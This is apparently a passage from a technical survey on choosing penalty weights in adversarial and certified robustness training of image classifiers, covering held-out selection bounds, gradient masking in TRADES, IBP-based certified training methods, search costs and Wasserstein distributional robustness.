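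For K = 10 and δ = 0.05, ln(2K/δ) is about 5.99. The guarantee is then about 11 percentage points with 1,000 held-out images and about 3.5 with 10,000. A grid of 100 weights raises these only to 13 and 4 points, because K appears only inside a logarithm. Tightening the guarantee to one point for ten candidates would take about 120,000 held-out images, twice as many as CIFAR-10 contains.

These margins are wide compared with the differences researchers hope to detect. Robey and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at ten fixed weights from 0.1 to 1.0, and the networks' accuracies under 20-step PGD ranged from 45.7% to 49.5%. With 1,000 held-out images, a grid search could select the worst of the ten and still satisfy the bound. With 10,000, the bound would rule out only the weakest few.

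But this is a worst-case bound, and a typical search does better. Hoeffding's inequality allows for accuracies near 50%, where sampling noise is greatest, and the derivation allows the sample to understate the best network's accuracy while overstating the winner's. Both networks are tested on the same images, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses this by counting only the images that exactly one of the two networks gets right. If these make up a share q of all n images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most √(q/n), which is one percentage point for q = 0.1 and n = 1,000. Comparing the best network with nine rivals at 95% confidence overall requires a margin of roughly 2.5 standard errors under a normal approximation. The margin is then about 2.5 points instead of 11, or 0.8 points with 10,000 images.

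Both calculations require that the held-out images have no influence on training and that K counts every candidate. If a researcher also picks the best of 200 epochs from each of ten runs, K is 2,000, and the bound at n = 1,000 rises from 11 points to 15. Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which picks new settings based on earlier scores, so the later networks depend on the held-out data and the derivation above does not apply to them.

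The guarantee also applies only to the networks trained during the search, not to the penalty weights used to train them. In one experiment, De Palma and colleagues chose α using networks trained on 80% of the training images, then trained a new network at that α on all of them. The bound does not cover the new network because it was not a candidate in the search. The best score in the search is also not a fair estimate of that network's accuracy, because the search chose the network for its high score. A fair estimate needs test images that were not used in the search, although much work on certified training tunes on the test set itself.

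### Scores that pick the wrong network

Researchers have to choose the penalty weight using a substitute for true robust accuracy, usually empirical robust accuracy or certified accuracy. If the substitute ranks the candidate weights wrongly, adding held-out images makes the search more likely to choose the wrong one.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) documented this for a weak attack in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-100 and kept the epoch with the highest validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. Two runs with β = 3 differed only in their random seed. One network scored 24.4% under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Anyone choosing between them by PGD accuracy would pick the second network, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack.

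Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to gradient masking. Around many images the second network's loss is so rugged that its gradients no longer lead to the perturbations that cause errors. AutoAttack's random search, which doesn't use gradients, still found such perturbations and by itself cut the network's accuracy to 12.2%.

Grid searches are especially exposed because the problem depends on the weight. At a constant learning rate and with batches of 256 images, PGD accuracy exceeded accuracy under random search by at least 8 points in all ten runs at β = 1, in seven of ten at β = 3 and in none at β = 6. A second experiment lowered the learning rate during training, as is common, and averaged three runs at each weight:

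| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 22.9 |
| 6 | 55.7 | 29.4 | 24.4 |

PGD accuracy barely differs across the three weights. A researcher who selects on the sum of clean and PGD accuracy would choose β = 1, which scores 91.5 against 87.1 and 85.1 for the other two. With AutoAttack in place of PGD, β = 3 has the highest sum, 81.5, and β = 1 has the lowest, 67.6.

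The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where it appeared in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at the higher weights. Running AutoAttack on the few best candidates would expose it. Li and colleagues also propose a check during training that needs less computation. After each epoch, they use the gradient to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the allowed perturbations from the point where PGD stopped. A large value means the attack did not converge, so they do not keep that epoch's network, and they add noise to some of the next epoch's training images. With this procedure, the affected seeds gave 24.5% under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack, about the same as the unaffected runs.

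Choosing networks by a certificate that is quick to compute, such as IBP, favours those that are easy to verify. A network scores well on IBP only if its interval bounds are tight. Branch and bound is much slower but certifies more images, because it splits ReLUs into their on and off cases and bounds each case separately. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, branch and bound certified between 61.7% and 63.8% of test images for three networks that De Palma and colleagues trained with different losses. IBP certified 0.00% for all three. A grid search scored by IBP would therefore choose almost any network trained mainly on the IBP bound over these three.

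It would also tend to choose too large an α. De Palma and colleagues found that IBP accuracy generally rises with α, but accuracy under tighter verifiers can peak and then fall.

CROWN, a verifier that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, is tighter than IBP but can still rank networks in the wrong order. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations at radius 2/255, and CROWN certified 53.2% of images for an IBP-trained network and 50.1% for an MTL-IBP network. But an attack reduced the IBP-trained network's accuracy to 57.5%, so no verifier could certify more than that. De Palma and colleagues had used branch and bound to certify 63.2% for an MTL-IBP network trained with the same settings.

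Kaulen and colleagues still searched with fast verifiers, then ran a complete one (a verifier that settles every case given enough time) on the finalists. This works well at radius 8/255, where the two verifiers ranked the MTL-IBP finalists almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. At 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33, though it comes from ten networks. Complete verification corrects the order among the finalists, but it doesn't reconsider networks that the fast verifier has already eliminated.

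Certified accuracy measured by a complete verifier with a time limit still favors networks that are easy to verify. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, includes a PGD-trained MNIST network with 98.97% accuracy under attack at radius 0.1. The benchmark lists this network's certified accuracy as about zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. An IBP-trained network had a certified accuracy of 98.26%.

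The IBP-trained network suits someone who needs proofs, because ease of verification is part of what they want. It is also a reasonable choice for someone who cares only about true robust accuracy. The PGD-trained network's true robust accuracy cannot exceed 98.97% on the test images, so the IBP-trained network is at most 0.71 points behind. In any grid search, the gap between the winner's certified accuracy and its best rival's accuracy under a strong attack limits how far the winner can fall behind in true robust accuracy. This limit is looser on CIFAR-10, where the two kinds of accuracy are usually several points apart.

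### Whether each loss generalises

Robey and colleagues raise a more basic objection to fixed weights. They argue that classical learning theory bounds the difference between training loss and loss on new data only for the summed loss, not for each term. If so, a penalty method has no guarantee on either clean or robust performance on new data.

Suppose the clean loss has weight w = 1 and training ends with a robust loss of R̂ = 1.0 and a clean loss of Ĉ = 0.5 on the training images. If R and C are the same losses on new data, a bound on the sum alone guarantees at best that R + C is close to 1.5. The robust loss could fall to 0.8 while the clean loss rises to 0.7, which would leave the sum unchanged but break a limit of 0.5 on clean loss. Since R is never smaller than C, (1 + w) · C cannot exceed R + w · C, so the sum does cap the clean loss, but in this example the cap is about 0.75.

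So the objection holds if a bound on the sum is all that one has. The theorem that Robey and colleagues prove for their own method, however, assumes more. It requires the objective and the constraint to be "learnable individually", which they state as uniform convergence of each loss. With high probability, for every θ,

|R(θ) − R̂(θ)| ≤ ζ_R and |C(θ) − Ĉ(θ)| ≤ ζ_C

where both margins shrink as the training set grows. "Every θ" includes the network that a fixed weight produces. Its clean loss on new data is therefore within ζ_C of its training value, and its robust loss within ζ_R. How the network was trained makes no difference.

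Bounds on sums can even supply the separate bounds. If the weighted sum generalises uniformly at two weights w₁ and w₂, with margins ζ₁ and ζ₂, subtracting one sum from the other gives

|C(θ) − Ĉ(θ)| ≤ (ζ₁ + ζ₂) / |w₁ − w₂|

With margins of 0.05 at weights 1 and 3, for example, the clean loss is within 0.05 of its training value. Uniform convergence may fail, however. Robey and colleagues cite growing evidence that it holds for the robust loss of deep networks, but no general proof. If it fails, neither their theorem's guarantee nor the one for fixed weights holds.

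Held-out data provide separate guarantees without that assumption. Suppose ten networks are each tested on 10,000 held-out examples for clean accuracy and for accuracy under a given attack. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all 20 measured accuracies are within 1.8 points of their true values with 95% confidence. A researcher who needs 85% clean accuracy can discard every network that scores below 86.8% and, from the rest, choose the one with the highest accuracy under the attack.

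The remaining part of the objection concerns the target for clean loss. A fixed weight gives a network whose clean loss on new data is close to its clean loss in training, whatever that turns out to be. The constrained method targets a clean loss of ρ, and under further conditions the near-optimality theorem guarantees a solution whose clean loss is at most slightly above ρ. A grid search gets close to ρ only if one of its weights happens to produce such a loss. The constrained method still has settings to choose, however, and Robey and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy under PGD on a small hold-out set, which exposes their method to the same sampling noise and risk of rewarding gradient masking.

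## Search cost and transfer of weights in practice

Tuning is especially slow in certified training, where proving that a network is robust can take several times as long as training it. Kaulen and colleagues searched for good settings for four methods that build on the IBP bound V(θ). Each method combines the bound with something different and has its own weight to tune.

### Four losses and their weights

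Training on V(θ) from the first step tends to be unstable, because an untrained network can turn small input intervals into very wide output intervals. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised the perturbation radius gradually from zero during a ramp-up period and added the clean loss to the objective:

κ · C(θ) + (1 − κ) · V(θ)

The weight κ balances clean loss against robust loss in the sum κ · C + (1 − κ) · V, where V replaces R. At κ = 1 the network trains on the clean loss alone. During the ramp-up κ falls, which shifts the emphasis to the bound. Dividing the sum by 1 − κ gives V + w · C with w = κ/(1 − κ), so κ = 0.5 corresponds to w = 1 and κ = 0.9 to w = 9.

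CROWN-IBP computes a tighter bound by using intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's straight-line enclosures for the output. Its training loss mixes the two bounds, and the mixture then takes the place of V in the sum with κ:

V(θ) = β · V_CROWN-IBP(θ) + (1 − β) · V_IBP(θ)

This β is unrelated to the β in TRADES. Both bounds are at least as high as the true worst-case loss, so any mixture of them is too. β affects how tight the bound is and how smoothly training runs. It starts at 1 because the tighter bound stabilizes the early epochs, and it may decrease later.

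SABR shrinks the region over which IBP bounds the loss. PGD first finds a damaging perturbation within the radius ε. IBP then bounds the loss over a small box around that point, with half-width τ · ε, placed so that it stays inside the allowed set. At radius 8/255 and τ = 0.25, each colour value in the box varies by at most 2/255 in either direction. The intervals are much narrower than they would be for the full region, but the result is no longer a valid bound on the robust loss, because the worst perturbation may lie outside the box.

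MTL-IBP minimizes α · V(θ) + (1 − α) · A(θ), where V(θ) is the IBP bound and A(θ) is the loss under an attack. This weighted sum can fall below the true robust loss whenever α is less than 1.

| Method | Weight | Loss when the weight is 0 | Loss when the weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | κ | IBP bound | Clean loss |
| CROWN-IBP | β | IBP bound | CROWN-IBP bound |
| SABR | τ | Attack loss | IBP bound over the full radius |
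| MTL-IBP | α | Attack loss | IBP bound |

Although α multiplies one of two losses, it is not a Lagrange multiplier, because MTL-IBP sets no limit on either loss. One could add a limit by minimising A(θ) subject to V(θ) ≤ ρ. The Lagrangian would then be A(θ) + ν · [V(θ) − ρ], which for a fixed ν has the same minimisers as MTL-IBP with α = ν/(1 + ν). Training could raise ν whenever V(θ) exceeded ρ and lower it otherwise. Without ρ, there is no threshold for deciding whether to raise or lower α. The same applies to κ and a limit on clean loss. No constraint would make τ a multiplier, because τ sets the size of a box and does not multiply a loss.

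Choosing the limit ρ on the certified bound would be hard in practice. An image is provably safe if its bound is below ln 2, about 0.69, because the correct class then keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed perturbation. If the bound averages 0.35 over all images, at most 0.35/0.69, or about half, can have a bound of 0.69 or more, so at least about half are provably safe. But *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand et al., 2024) reports an average IBP loss of 1.92 for networks trained on the IBP bound alone on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. A limit strict enough to guarantee anything useful seems unachievable in that setting, and finding a feasible one would take some trial and error.

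### Values that do not carry over

The values selected in two large tuning efforts suggest that a good weight for one task is not always good for the next, so researchers have to search more than once. *CTBENCH* tuned MTL-IBP over α = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for small radii and over 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for large ones. Kaulen and colleagues let both α and τ range from 0.001 to 0.5. Both efforts used a seven-layer convolutional network. Tiny ImageNet, the third benchmark in the table, contains small photographs in 200 classes.

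| Benchmark and radius | α, *CTBENCH* | α, Kaulen and colleagues | τ, *CTBENCH* | τ, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.012 to 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.216 to 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.305 to 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

On CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* chose an α 50 times larger at radius 8/255 than at 2/255, with the same images and architecture. On MNIST, it chose 0.02 at radius 0.1 and 0.5 at radius 0.3. The CROWN-IBP weight β instead decreases as the radius grows. In the configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list, its final value is between 0.87 and 1 at radius 2/255 and below 0.06 at 8/255.

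α probably rises because a complete verifier can make up for loose interval bounds at a small radius but much less at a large one. At radius 2/255, interval bounds certify only 0.62% of test images for the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH*, while branch and bound certifies 64.41%. Training can therefore put little weight on the IBP bound and still produce a network that a good verifier can certify. *CTBENCH* also measured how close each network's interval bounds are to the best possible ones. At small radii, the networks with looser bounds had higher certified accuracy. This pattern disappeared at large radii, where all the certified networks had much tighter bounds.

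Even at the same radius, the two efforts chose values of τ for SABR on Tiny ImageNet that differ by a factor of at least 200. *CTBENCH* mostly kept τ from earlier papers and raised it in steps of 0.1 where that helped. Its network reached 30.58% clean and 20.96% certified accuracy, while one of the networks that Kaulen and colleagues found reached 42.10% and 27.42%. This improvement cannot be attributed to the smaller τ alone, because their configuration also trained at 1.27 times the test radius and ran its attack over an even larger region. Changing those settings changes the losses that the weight balances, so a value copied from another paper may work well only with that paper's other settings. Some values in the table also lie at the edge of the range that Kaulen and colleagues searched, so better ones may lie outside it.

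De Palma and colleagues needed a far smaller weight when they used MTL-IBP to improve accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy. They trained only on single-step attacks, which save computation but can cause catastrophic overfitting, where a network withstands the single-step attack but loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD. Adding a little of the IBP bound to the loss prevented this. With FGSM on CIFAR-10, the smallest α that worked among those they tried was 10⁻⁸ at radius 8/255 and 10⁻⁷ at 24/255. *CTBENCH*'s α for certified accuracy at 8/255 is 50 million times larger than the α they needed at that radius.

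Most of the difference probably comes from the scale of the bound. Their network has 18 layers instead of seven, and interval widths can multiply from layer to layer. In one of their runs, the IBP loss exceeded 10¹⁷ in the first epoch. Even with α = 10⁻⁸, a loss of that size would add 10⁹ to the sum, whereas the cross-entropy of a random guess among ten classes is 2.3.

Mixing the logarithms of the two losses, as a method called Exp-IBP does, removes much of this dependence on scale. Its loss is A^(1−α) · V^α. If V becomes a thousand times larger everywhere, the whole loss grows by a constant factor, and the direction of its gradient stays the same. De Palma and colleagues tuned both losses on three data sets, using a single-step attack with added noise:

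| Data set | α in MTL-IBP | α in Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.002 |

The largest and smallest values differ by a factor of about 3.6 million for MTL-IBP but only ten for Exp-IBP. Part of the apparent difference between tasks is therefore a difference in units, which a better choice of loss can reduce. Changing the loss does not remove the problem, however. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a longer training schedule, De Palma and colleagues chose α = 0.005 for Exp-IBP at radius 8/255 and 0.75 at 16/255.

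They also tested ForwAbs, which penalizes an upper estimate of the interval widths and needs less computation than IBP. On CIFAR-10 with the short schedule, they selected a coefficient of 10⁻²⁴ for the 18-layer network, 10⁻¹⁰ for a seven-layer one and 10⁻⁸ for a five-layer one. For the five-layer network, they first tried only large values and selected 10. They extended the search after a tiny coefficient worked well on the seven-layer network, and 10⁻⁸, nine orders of magnitude smaller than their first choice, gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack. They could not have told from the first search's scores that such a small value would work better.

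Earlier results for TRADES show a milder version of the same difficulty. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changing β moved clean accuracy by almost ten points on CIFAR-10 but by only a quarter of a point on MNIST. Li and colleagues found that low values of β caused gradient masking much more often on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

### Searching for a whole Pareto front

Since the best weight depends on the other settings, Kaulen and colleagues tuned the weight and the other settings together. Their search covers 12 settings for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP, and 14 for SABR and MTL-IBP. The settings include the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up and the radius used in training. A grid with three values for each of 14 settings would require training about 4.8 million networks.

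They used Bayesian optimisation instead. Each run first trains ten networks with random settings, then fits one statistical model to their clean accuracies and another to their certified accuracies. The models predict both accuracies for untried settings and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The search then trains a network with the settings that have the largest expected increase in the area under the Pareto front, refits the models and repeats. For example, a network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy covers an area of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A second network with 75% clean and 64% certified accuracy would add 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03.

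For every method and benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues did three runs with different random seeds, each training 100 networks, and merged the results into one front. They set minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, to avoid using trials on networks too inaccurate to be useful. They then checked networks from the front with a complete verifier, which could take up to 1,000 seconds per image. If a front held more than five networks, they grouped those with nearly identical scores and checked one from each group.

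The next table compares some of the networks they found with published ones. The published figures for SABR and CROWN-IBP come from the papers that introduced those methods, and the others come from *CTBENCH*.

| Method | Benchmark | Published: clean / certified (%) | After the search: clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 71.52 / 53.97 | 76.78 / 59.86 |
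| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| MTL-IBP | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

SABR gained more than a point of both clean and certified accuracy at radius 2/255. CROWN-IBP gained 5.3 points of clean accuracy and 5.9 points of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as nearly 6 points of clean accuracy, but in their table the larger gain is in certified accuracy. The original CROWN-IBP network had a different architecture and training schedule, which could also explain some or all of the gain. *CTBENCH* is a closer comparison because it used the same architecture. Its CROWN-IBP network reached 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy, against 76.33% and 60.94% for another network from the search. However,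 *CTBENCH* used a shortcut for computing the loss that Kaulen and colleagues left out on CIFAR-10 because it generally lowered performance.

At radius 8/255, the search mostly improved clean accuracy and left certified accuracy unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as noise because that was the largest standard deviation they saw when retraining networks with three seeds. By that standard, MTL-IBP did not improve at all at this radius.

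They also retrained published configurations with their own code to check whether the code explained the gains. At radius 2/255, clean accuracy was within about half a point of the published value for MTL-IBP, SABR and IBP, and four points lower for CROWN-IBP, so the code gave them no advantage.

Varying α alone at radius 2/255 gave weaker results, so the gains from tuning all the settings together can't be credited to the weight alone. Kaulen and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in predicted accuracy each setting accounts for. The weights ranked high for every method (κ for IBP and CROWN-IBP, τ for SABR and α for MTL-IBP), and the training radius and attack strength were often influential too.

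Thorough tuning can matter more than a new loss function. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) replace the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a term that trains the network to give the same predictions on perturbed images as a separate, adversarially trained teacher gives on clean ones. The method keeps α fixed, and on Tiny ImageNet they tried eight values from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering α raised clean accuracy, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

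With their chosen settings, Melis and colleagues reached 40.06% clean and 28.19% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. They describe the certified figure, which is 0.5 points above the MTL-IBP result in *CTBENCH*, as the state of the art. But Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.45% certified accuracy with the older MTL-IBP loss at nearly the same clean accuracy, 39.80%. On CIFAR-10, the new loss has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks that Melis and colleagues compare, though by less than half a point at either radius. At radius 8/255, SortNet, a specialised network without ReLUs, reaches 40.39%, against 35.84% for the new loss. The new loss might improve further with a comparable search, so until someone runs one, the Tiny ImageNet result is weak evidence about which loss is better.

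All these searches select networks by their scores on the test images, which is a weakness. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, but they also repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for validation, and evaluated the resulting fronts on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test set dominated those tuned on the validation set for every method at radius 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these methods perform on new images. They are probably right, since choosing among 300 networks by test score favours those that score well on the test set by chance. However, setting images aside also leaves fewer to train on, which could account for part of the gap.

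### What a search costs

Robust training takes longer than ordinary training even for a single penalty weight. *CTBENCH* reports the compute for one training step as a multiple of that for an ordinary step: 2 for IBP, 4 for CROWN-IBP, and M + 2 for SABR and MTL-IBP, where M is the number of attack steps. SABR with eight attack steps therefore needs about ten times as much compute as ordinary training.

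Verification often takes longer than training. In *CTBENCH*, training one MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 took about 10 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), and certifying it took about 75. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the grid searches behind *CTBENCH* needed up to 250 evaluations. At these speeds, training 250 networks would take more than three months, and complete verification of all of them would take more than two years. Searches therefore rank candidates with fast verifiers, even though this risks ranking them wrongly.

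Kaulen and colleagues report the time for their own searches, in which each job used one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. Adding up the four methods gives these totals:

| Benchmark | Search (hours) | Complete verification of finalists (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 877 | 3,883 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,253 | 1,605 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 5,397 | 1,714 |

The total is about 14,700 hours, or 20 months on a single GPU. This excludes the repeated searches with a validation set and the tests of other architectures. Verification takes longest at radius 2/255, where the selected weights leave the interval bounds loose and the verifier has to split more cases. Verifying an MTL-IBP network took an average of 47 seconds per image at this radius, compared with 12 seconds at 8/255. Training with a low α therefore preserves clean accuracy but makes verification slower.

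Much of the verification time is unnecessary if the aim is only to choose a configuration. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues shortened the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, which cut the total time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. This is a six- to sevenfold reduction, although they describe it as more than tenfold. Most of the same networks stayed on the front. On Tiny ImageNet they needed 250 seconds per image, which cut the time from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 hours for SABR. The shorter limits lower the certified accuracy of each network because the verifier times out on more images, so a final result still needs the long limit.

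Kaulen and colleagues advise cutting verification time before reducing the number of networks trained, because training fewer networks is riskier. Over the second half of the trials, the area under the front grew by less than 1% in some cases but by 9% for SABR on Tiny ImageNet.

### Weights that follow a preset schedule

A weight can change during training. Several later IBP methods dropped the clean term and trained on the bound alone after a short warm-up. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for a starting value of κ and a final value no higher than that, and moved κ gradually from one to the other during the ramp-up. They conclude that the shift from clean to certified loss is crucial for IBP and CROWN-IBP and that researchers should not have abandoned it.

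Their selected configurations support a slightly different conclusion. The search defined the final κ as a fraction of the starting value, and applying the listed fractions gives these values for CIFAR-10:

| Method and radius | Clean / certified accuracy (%) | κ at the start | κ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 75.26 / 54.29 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| IBP, 2/255 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
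| IBP, 2/255 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 79.49 / 54.13 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| IBP, 8/255 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| IBP, 8/255 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

All of these networks still give the clean loss some weight at the end of training. Across the three benchmarks, κ finishes above 0.45 in 17 of the 18 configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list for the two methods. In two of the 18, both on Tiny ImageNet, it does not change. The networks may have improved mainly because the clean loss kept a substantial weight to the end, whether or not that weight changed during training. *CTBENCH* would have missed this improvement because it never gave the clean loss more than 30% of the weight, and for IBP it selected 0% on every benchmark.

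Separating the two explanations would require another search with κ held constant and all the other settings free, followed by a comparison of the fronts. Kaulen and colleagues do not report such a search. Their importance scores cannot distinguish the explanations either, because a high score for the starting and final values of κ shows that its level matters but not that it has to change.

De Palma and colleagues compared constant and changing weights for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. One version raised both α and the radius of the interval bound from zero to their final values over 25 epochs, and the other kept both constant. MTL-IBP could use α = 10⁻⁶ with the gradual increase, but without it needed α = 10⁻¹⁵ to avoid numerical failures and networks that gave every image the same label. The IBP loss on validation images was 9.9 with the gradual increase and 44.5 without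 it for MTL-IBP, and 69.1 and 185.5 for SABR. Accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack was slightly lower with the gradual increase. This is better evidence that gradual changes help, although the weight and the radius changed together and either could be responsible.

Both studies concern schedules fixed before training, so the weight depends only on the epoch. In the first row of the table, κ falls from 0.98 to 0.89 over 89 epochs, and it would follow the same path whether the clean loss were 0.5 or 1.5. A multiplier for a limit of 1.0 on clean loss would instead fall towards zero at a loss of 0.5 and rise at 1.5. A preset schedule also adds to the search, because its starting value, final value and length all need tuning.

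These experiments do not test whether learning the weight would help certified training. None of the methods compared by Kaulen and colleagues, by Melis and colleagues, or in *CTBENCH* adjusts its weight to meet a stated constraint, so the three studies do not directly compare a learned weight with a well-tuned fixed one. Such a comparison would need to search for the fixed weight as thoroughly as Kaulen and colleagues did. Otherwise, the learned weight could appear several points better only because the fixed one was poorly tuned.

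## The weight that limits the adversary's perturbations

The penalty weight γ on an adversary's perturbations is the multiplier for a cap on how far the adversary may move the data on average, and training can adjust γ to meet that cap. The mixing weight α in MTL-IBP is not tied to a stated limit of this kind.

### A budget for the whole data set

The usual threat model limits the perturbation of every image to the same radius ε. Wasserstein distributional robustness instead limits the average transport cost over the whole data distribution to r, so the adversary can perturb some images more than others. The function c(z, z′) gives the cost of changing a data point z (an image with its label) into z′. A common choice is the squared distance between the two images, or infinity if the labels differ. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one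 into the other, and the adversary may choose any distribution within distance r of the data distribution.

Suppose four images lie 2, 6, 10 and 30 units from the nearest point where the network's answer changes. If the adversary can move each image by at most 8 units, it can change the answer on the first two. If only the average distance is limited to 8, it can move the images a total of 32 units, and changing the first three answers takes only 18. Any attack that moves every image by at most 8 also meets the average limit, so the adversary with the average limit is at least as strong. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) designed attacks that use this freedom by leaving misclassified images alone and making larger perturbations to images far from the decision boundary.

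*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary PGD with an attack whose budget caps the root mean square of the perturbation sizes. With both budgets set to 8/255, five robust CIFAR-10 networks were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate under the root-mean-square attack than under PGD.

### From a budget to a price

Let S(r) be the highest average loss that an adversary with budget r can cause. Computing it directly would require a search over all nearby distributions. Duality reduces this to a search over a single number:

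S(r) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γr + E[φ(z)] }

φ(z) = sup over z′ of { ℓ(z′) − γ · c(z, z′) }

In φ, the adversary has no budget but pays γ for each unit of cost, and it can treat every data point separately.

Half of this result takes one line to prove. Suppose the adversary moves each z to some z′ at an average cost of at most r. For any γ ≥ 0, the quantity γ · (r − E[c(z, z′)]) is then at least zero, so

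E[ℓ(z′)] ≤ E[ℓ(z′)] + γ · (r − E[c(z, z′)]) = γr + E[ℓ(z′) − γ · c(z, z′)] ≤ γr + E[φ(z)]

The last inequality holds because φ(z) is the largest value that ℓ(z′) − γ · c(z, z′) can take. Every penalty weight γ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case loss. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, state this for any continuous loss and cost. There is no duality gap even when the loss has many peaks, because the adversary chooses a distribution. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the average loss and the constraint are both linear in the plan for moving the data. The adversary can also split the probability at one point equally between two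 places. This is the same kind of randomisation as tossing a coin to choose between two networks, which closes the duality gap in the problem of limiting clean loss.

The slope of the bound with respect to γ is the budget r minus the average transport cost of the perturbations that the adversary chooses at that γ. This average falls as γ increases, so the bound is lowest where the average equals r.

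### An example with one parameter

Let each data point be a number z, with loss θz and cost (z′ − z)². At price γ, the adversary maximises θz′ − γ(z′ − z)². Setting the derivative to zero gives a shift of θ/(2γ), so φ(z) = θz + θ²/(4γ). The bound on the added loss is then

γr + θ²/(4γ)

and the adversary's average cost, the budget implied by the price, is θ²/(4γ²). With θ = 2 and r = 0.01:

| γ | Shift of each point | Implied budget | Bound on the added loss |
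|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52 |

A budget of 0.01 lets the adversary shift every point by 0.1, so the true added loss is 0.2. The weight γ = 10 gives a bound of exactly 0.2. The weights γ = 2 and γ = 50 both give 0.52, which is a valid bound but 2.6 times the true value. Training at γ = 2 prepares the model for an adversary with 25 times the intended budget, and training at γ = 50 prepares it for one with 1/25 of the intended budget.

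The penalty weight γ that enforces a budget r is |θ|/(2√r), so it changes as θ is trained. If θ falls from 2 to 1 while γ stays at 10, the implied budget drops from 0.01 to 0.0025. A fixed weight thus weakens the adversary as the model becomes less sensitive to its input, which is the aim of robust training. It also penalises sensitivity differently, adding θ²/(4γ) to the loss, whereas a fixed budget adds √r · |θ|.

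### Training with a fixed price

Sinha and colleagues fix γ before training, rather than prescribing r, and minimise the average of φ. For each training example, the algorithm starts from the original image, takes gradient steps that raise the loss minus γ times the cost, and then updates the network on the perturbed image. This takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

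These methods replace the perturbation budget with a penalty because a large penalty weight γ makes the adversary's problem easy to solve. Suppose the loss is smooth in the input, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Its curvature is then at most L in any direction. If the penalty has curvature of at least 1, subtracting γ times the penalty from the loss leaves a curvature of at most L − γ, which is negative when γ exceeds L. The resulting function is strongly concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches quickly.

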